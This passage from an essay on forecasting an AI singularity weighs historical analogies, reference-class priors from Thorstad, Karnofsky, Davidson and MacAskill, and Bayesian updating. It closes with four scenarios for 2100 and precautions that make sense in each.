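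Crafts also doubts the parallel because productivity grew slowly in the Industrial Revolution and labour's share of income hardly fell. He thinks economists who want an example of fast, labour-saving progress that badly hurt workers' share "must look elsewhere". This counts against pessimists who treat Engels' pause as a preview of AI, but it doesn't help optimists either, since British workers never faced the kind of change that people now fear.

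Engines first made the labour of horses more valuable and later made it almost worthless. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, because goods had to be hauled to and from the stations. Then engines became smaller and cheaper, and horses lost nearly all their work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. The comparison with human workers is imperfect, because people own property and can vote.

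Being needed was not enough to protect people. Plantation owners needed the labour of the people they enslaved, who could not leave or refuse without risking terrible violence. British workers did better partly because they could withhold their labour by striking or emigrating, and could eventually vote. If AI makes human labour unnecessary, the freedom to withhold it would protect people less.

How people treat animals is the nearest precedent for living alongside much more capable minds. Chickens suffer on a vast scale because people want cheap meat and chickens can't object effectively, even though people didn't set out to harm them and most would say that cruelty to animals is wrong. Superintelligent machines might have much better aims towards people than people have towards chickens, but nothing in the history of farming suggests that greater intelligence alone makes the stronger party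 kind.

Some lessons from the earlier cases would hold even if people were no longer needed. An average can rise while millions lose, and a change that is good for later generations can be bad for the one that goes through it. The earlier cases are a much weaker guide to how long people would wait for the benefits. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, 60 years of slow wage growth would last only six. But British towns needed decades to build sewers and settle the political fights over who would pay for them, and faster invention would not necessarily shorten such fights.

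## How much weight the claim deserves in a view of the next hundred years

Governments already make plans that reach to 2100, for instance for sea walls and nuclear waste. They have to decide now how likely a singularity is and whether the possibility should change those plans. Their estimate depends heavily on their *prior*, the probability they gave a singularity before looking at any evidence about AI.

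### Who has the burden of proof

Thorstad thinks we should assign a low prior probability to the claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim, meaning one that was improbable to begin with, and holds that such claims require extraordinary evidence. Its supporters therefore have to do more than show that such growth is physically possible, or offer a few suggestive reasons to expect it.

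Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that he first reacted in much the same way but changed his mind. Explosive growth looks like an unprecedented break from the steady growth of the past 200 years, but less so when compared with the much longer history of accelerating growth. If that acceleration resumed, growth would become explosive this century. On this longer view, a permanent end to the acceleration also needs explaining.

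Karnofsky's argument relies on the long acceleration in history, while Thorstad cites the recent slowdown in population growth as a warning that fast growth often slows. Karnofsky is also defending a claim about economic output, and Thorstad is attacking one about machine intelligence. A new acceleration in output would transform the economy, but it wouldn't show that machines were about to exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. The long history makes the economic claim less extraordinary but gives much less support to the claim about intelligence.

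### One claim, five priors

Thorstad and Karnofsky chose different *reference classes*, the sets of past cases with which they compare the new one. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule is a simple way to turn such a set into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* tries, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The table uses this rule for prophecies and AI milestones, and a plain average for growth modes counted by the calendar. The other two rows take yearly figures from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) and extend them to 2100. Those figures are about AGI, not a singularity.

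| Reference class | Past cases | Chance it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of an imminent new age | Say 100 failures and no successes | 1% |
| Changes of growth mode, counted by the calendar | Two in 12,000 years | 1% by 2100 |
| Changes of growth mode, counted by how much technology advanced | The same two | At most 27% by 2100 |
| Technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, with a median wait of 75 years | 17% to 38% by 2100 |
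| Famous AI milestones | Chess, Go, a mathematical olympiad gold medal and, in November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, all reached | 83% for the next one |

Every row has an obvious weakness. Most prophets of a new age had no mechanism that anyone could test. Counting by the calendar gives a century of the Stone Age the same weight as the twentieth century, even though far more people were inventing things in the twentieth. People eventually built all eleven of Davidson's technologies, and he admits that this makes the record look too good. His list leaves out failures such as the alchemists' centuries of trying to make gold. The list of AI milestones leaves out those that AI hasn't reached, such as a robot that can do any household chore.

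Someone who knows only that "a singularity is coming" resembles past prophecies might reasonably start with a probability of 1%. But companies are spending enormous sums on building AGI, so technologies under development are a more relevant comparison than prophecies. Davidson considers them the most informative of the reference classes he used. That class gives a prior only for AGI, and a singularity would also require the self-improvement loop to run for long enough.

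### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson's method can be understood as a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year they learn only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson estimates how likely they should think AGI is to arrive by a given date.

Laplace's rule gives a bad answer here, because with no tries at all it gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), an even chance of AGI in the very first year. Davidson replaces that 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*. His central value is 1 in 300, and he considers anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. In the simplest version, each year of failure adds one to the second number:

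- In 1956, the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300.
- After 64 failed years, at the end of 2020, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364.
- The chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 is then about 4%.

So 64 years of failure hardly matter to someone who expected AGI to take centuries. The estimate for 2036 rises to 8% if Davidson counts researchers' work instead of years, and to 15% if he counts computing power. Both were growing so fast that a large share of all the effort ever made would fall in the 16 years to 2036. After weighing the versions and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

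A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI is. Davidson fairly replied that the trials are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty about how much effort AGI will take. Still, the 20% estimate is a disciplined guess, because he sets most of the inputs by judgement.

Updating the calculation to include six more years without AGI lowers the simplest estimate for 2100 only from 18% to 17%. In the same six years, AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous theorems. Davidson deliberately left this kind of progress out of the method because he wanted a starting point to which people could add evidence about AI itself.

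The evidence of 2026 has also undermined one of Davidson's reference classes, unsolved mathematical conjectures. He used a finding that a conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, though he thought conjectures the least informative comparison. Such rates depend on who is working on the problems and searching for existing solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that lists the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", in some cases because someone had found a solution that was already years old. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten open problems. The company put the computing cost at roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.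 A rate measured on human mathematicians is therefore a poor guide to how long problems will now stay unsolved. Other base rates could become unreliable in the same way if AI takes over the work they describe.

### What evidence does to a prior

Odds make it easy to combine a prior with new evidence. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 6 to 9, a 40% chance. For someone who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, the same evidence raises the odds to 6 to 99, about 6%.

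These two people could agree about every experiment and still give the claim very different probabilities. More evidence would bring their estimates together, but it would have to be strong. To reach 40%, the person at 1% would need evidence that is 66 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

AI's success in mathematics may be weaker evidence for a singularity than it seems. That success would be very likely if a singularity were coming, but also fairly likely if AI were a powerful technology that spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If the chances were 90% and 45%, the evidence would only double the odds of a singularity relative to slow spread. A lasting rise in productivity growth would better distinguish the two, because it is much less likely if AI spreads slowly.

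It is easy to count related evidence several times. Suppose someone doubles the odds that the claim is true for each of the ten problems that OpenAI's model solved. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises a 1% prior to 91%. But one model solved all ten, so once it had solved the first few, the rest were much less surprising. Together they might justify little more than a single doubling.

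### The chance of living at the most important time

Some people also give the claim a low prior because it would make our time suspiciously special. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) defines a time's influence as the amount of good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then, rather than investing it for later. He asks whether people today would be among the most influential who ever live if civilisation goes on to settle other stars.

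His first argument treats each of us as a person picked at random from all of history, including the future. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, each of us has a 1 in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. To raise this to 1 in 10, we would need evidence that is about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of about three.

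MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy". If someone deals from a supposedly shuffled pack and the cards come out in perfect order, the pack was probably never shuffled. Likewise, people who conclude that they live at the most important moment ever have more reason to suspect their reasoning than to believe the conclusion. The Chinese statesman Li Si made a similar claim more than 2,000 years ago, when he urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

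His second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who summoned storms, and would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it. People in 2200 may likewise know better than we do.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the tiny prior comes from assuming a vast future, whereas people who call this century decisive often do so because they fear it may be the last. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of his example are the last generation, the prior is at least 1 in 77,000, which is still small but more than a thousand times as high as 1 in 100 million. He also finds a tension between the two arguments, because the second depends on people today being more influential than everyone before them, which the first would make very improbable.

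Karnofsky accepts that the argument has force, and says it was probably his main reason for doubt. He starts from a version about centuries instead of people. Humans may have a thousand to 100,000 centuries in all, so a random one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He gives this century a 15% to 30% chance. He justifies the higher figure by arguing that this century isn't random, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and serious work on AI began less than a hundred years ago.

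The *"Most Important Century" Series* adds that the cautious view also puts us at a strange time in history. Even if people took 500 years, or 100,000, to spread through the galaxy, we would still be living almost at the start on a scale of billions of years. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that nothing about our position could be unusual, but a poor reason to expect the change by 2100, since the same argument works equally well for 2500.

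MacAskill thinks fast growth is the best argument for the other side. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth like today's must therefore be temporary, and the inventions that decide the future may well come while it lasts. But it could last a few thousand years.

He has since moved much closer to Karnofsky. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said he had informally compared forecasts based on how often similar things happen with forecasts based on how a particular system works. The second kind had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He wished he had kept a proper record to guard against remembering only the successes. He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on his memory. Spending on AI can grow from a tiny share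 of the economy to a large one only once, so the years when it does should bring unusually fast progress.

Machines could transform human life this century without making it the most influential time ever, just as industry transformed Britain without settling the future for good. The low prior probability of such a century therefore counts mainly against the version of the singularity in which the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, decides everything that follows.

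### Multiplying the steps to a good outcome

None of these priors covers whether the result would be good. Suppose a good outcome requires machines with good aims, no small group in control of them, and people who can still correct mistakes. If each condition has an 80% chance and the three are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. If the same things, such as whether governments are competent, cause all three to succeed or fail together, the chance is 80%. If no two ever fail together, it is 40%.

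The true figure is probably between 51% and 80%, since careful governments and companies would help with all three. If the transformation has a 40% chance of happening, the chance of a good one is 20% to 32%. If it has a 6% chance, the chance of a good one is 3% to 5%.

Long chains of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. If each step has a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 35% for ten steps and 12% for twenty. A pessimist could give a good outcome a 12% chance by listing twenty such steps that it requires, and an optimist could do the same for a bad one. If both were right, there would be a 76% chance of something that neither expected.

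In 2021 Karnofsky gave about a two-thirds chance that AI would be able to automate scientific progress by 2100. He then gave at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least 50% that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these figures gives about 17%. He correctly states each chance on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. People often give the later steps the chances they have today, but those steps might be much easier in a world that had already automated science.

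A useful check is to estimate the overall probability directly as well. If the direct estimate is 40% and the chain gives 5%, at least one is wrong, and the chain's extra numbers don't automatically make it the better estimate.

### Disagreements about history

Better technical knowledge might not settle much of this. Fisher and Severini argue that the debate over whether AI will transform society comes mostly from different assumptions about history. They describe two camps, "transformationalists" and sceptics, who answer three questions differently:

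1. Can a machine be truly intelligent, and could people tell?
2. How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will innovation outrun the obstacles to it, keep level with them, or fall behind?

Kurzweil relied on milestone data that Modis had largely collected, but he saw exponential growth in it, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve. Neither shape is a safe guide to the future. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but it has since passed 90%.

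Fisher and Severini also suspect that these assumptions influence expert surveys. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys of AI researchers instead, but people like Kurzweil may have shaped the views of many respondents. If so, a survey median partly reflects the reasoning Bostrom rejected.

Their thesis fits 2100 better than 2030. With the right experiments, companies could largely answer the technical question of how strongly AI speeds up AI research. AI's results in mathematics have made the first question less important in practice, since a machine that proves theorems can change the economy whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. The third question stays open, because no experiment can show whether obstacles will accumulate in the 2070s.

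This is a reason to keep the different assumptions about the next century separate rather than average them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people in 2100 will be four times as rich as today, and a 10% chance that they will be a thousand times as rich. The average is about 104 times, which hardly anyone expects and would be a bad basis for any plan.

### What official projections leave out

Most official projections for 2100 make only one of these assumptions. The population figures in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* are based on past trends in births, deaths and migration, so they reflect AI only as far as it has already changed those trends. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports that the UN projects the population to rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100.

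Population is one of the easier things to predict, because most of the people who will be alive in 2050 have already been born. Yet the UN's projection for 2100 fell by 700 million in ten years. Over the same decade, the UN raised its estimate of the chance that population will peak this century from around 30% to about 80%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) still describes a new study that looks ahead to 2300.

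Climate scenarios rely on similar assumptions about the economy. Many use five growth paths that economists published in the 2010s, none of which includes explosive growth. Income per person rises by between 1% and 2.8% a year until 2100, which makes people about two and a half times as rich as in 2010 on the slowest path and about 12 times as rich on the fastest.

Surveys of economists also imply that explosive growth is very unlikely. In a 2018 study by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and Nordhaus, the experts' combined forecast was for income per person to grow about 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. One decade of 30% annual growth would raise the average for the whole period to 4.9%. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the chance of an average that high is below 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, thought explosive growth by 2100 was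 about as likely as not.

The projections can reasonably leave AI out because they are meant to show where known trends lead. But it is a mistake to treat them as the full range of what could happen. A planner who uses only these figures in effect gives a singularity a probability of zero, usually without having considered the possibility.

### Four branches for 2100

Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds, in which innovation falls behind its obstacles, keeps up with them, or outruns them. Karnofsky adds a fourth, collapse. Events in the next 10 to 20 years could make each of the four more or less likely.

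| Branch | The world in 2100 | Signs that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Incomes have almost stopped rising and the population is shrinking | AI spending falls, and growth per person stays below 1% for a decade |
| Steady progress | People are about four times as rich, and most adults still work | Firms that adopted AI early stop gaining, and labour keeps its share of income |
| Explosive growth | Machines do nearly all the work, for better or worse | World growth passes its 1960s peak of about 6%, and AI research speeds up even without more chips |
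| Collapse | War, disease or an AI disaster has destroyed much of what people built | Arms treaties lapse, and serious accidents with AI or biology become more common |

A sign is useful only if it is more likely in one branch than in the others. Another famous proof would fit both steady progress and explosive growth, so it would do little to distinguish between them. Writing the signs down in advance also helps, because otherwise people tend to decide afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.

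The explosive-growth scenario needs to be split again because it includes both the best and the worst outcomes. Growth figures can't show which is coming. Better signs would be whether outsiders can inspect the most capable systems, whether one group or several control them, and whether voters can still change the rules.

Some choices make sense in every branch. Defences against pandemics would save lives even if AI never helped anyone make a biological weapon. Independent measurements of how fast AI research is going cost little and would give early evidence of which branch is more likely. Laws on AI that expire unless parliaments renew them would limit the damage from a wrong guess. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several dangers, such as new weapons and concentrated power, that would be worth guarding against even if technology advanced at its usual speed.

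For choices like these, it hardly matters whether the chance of a singularity is 6% or 40%. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than either. The exact figure matters more when a precaution has serious drawbacks, such as a long worldwide pause in AI development, which would delay new medicines as well as dangers. Some choices would be reckless even at 40%. A government that stopped paying into its pension fund because it expected machines to make everyone rich soon would save money if that happened, but it would leave old people poor if the singularity never came or didn't make everyone rich.
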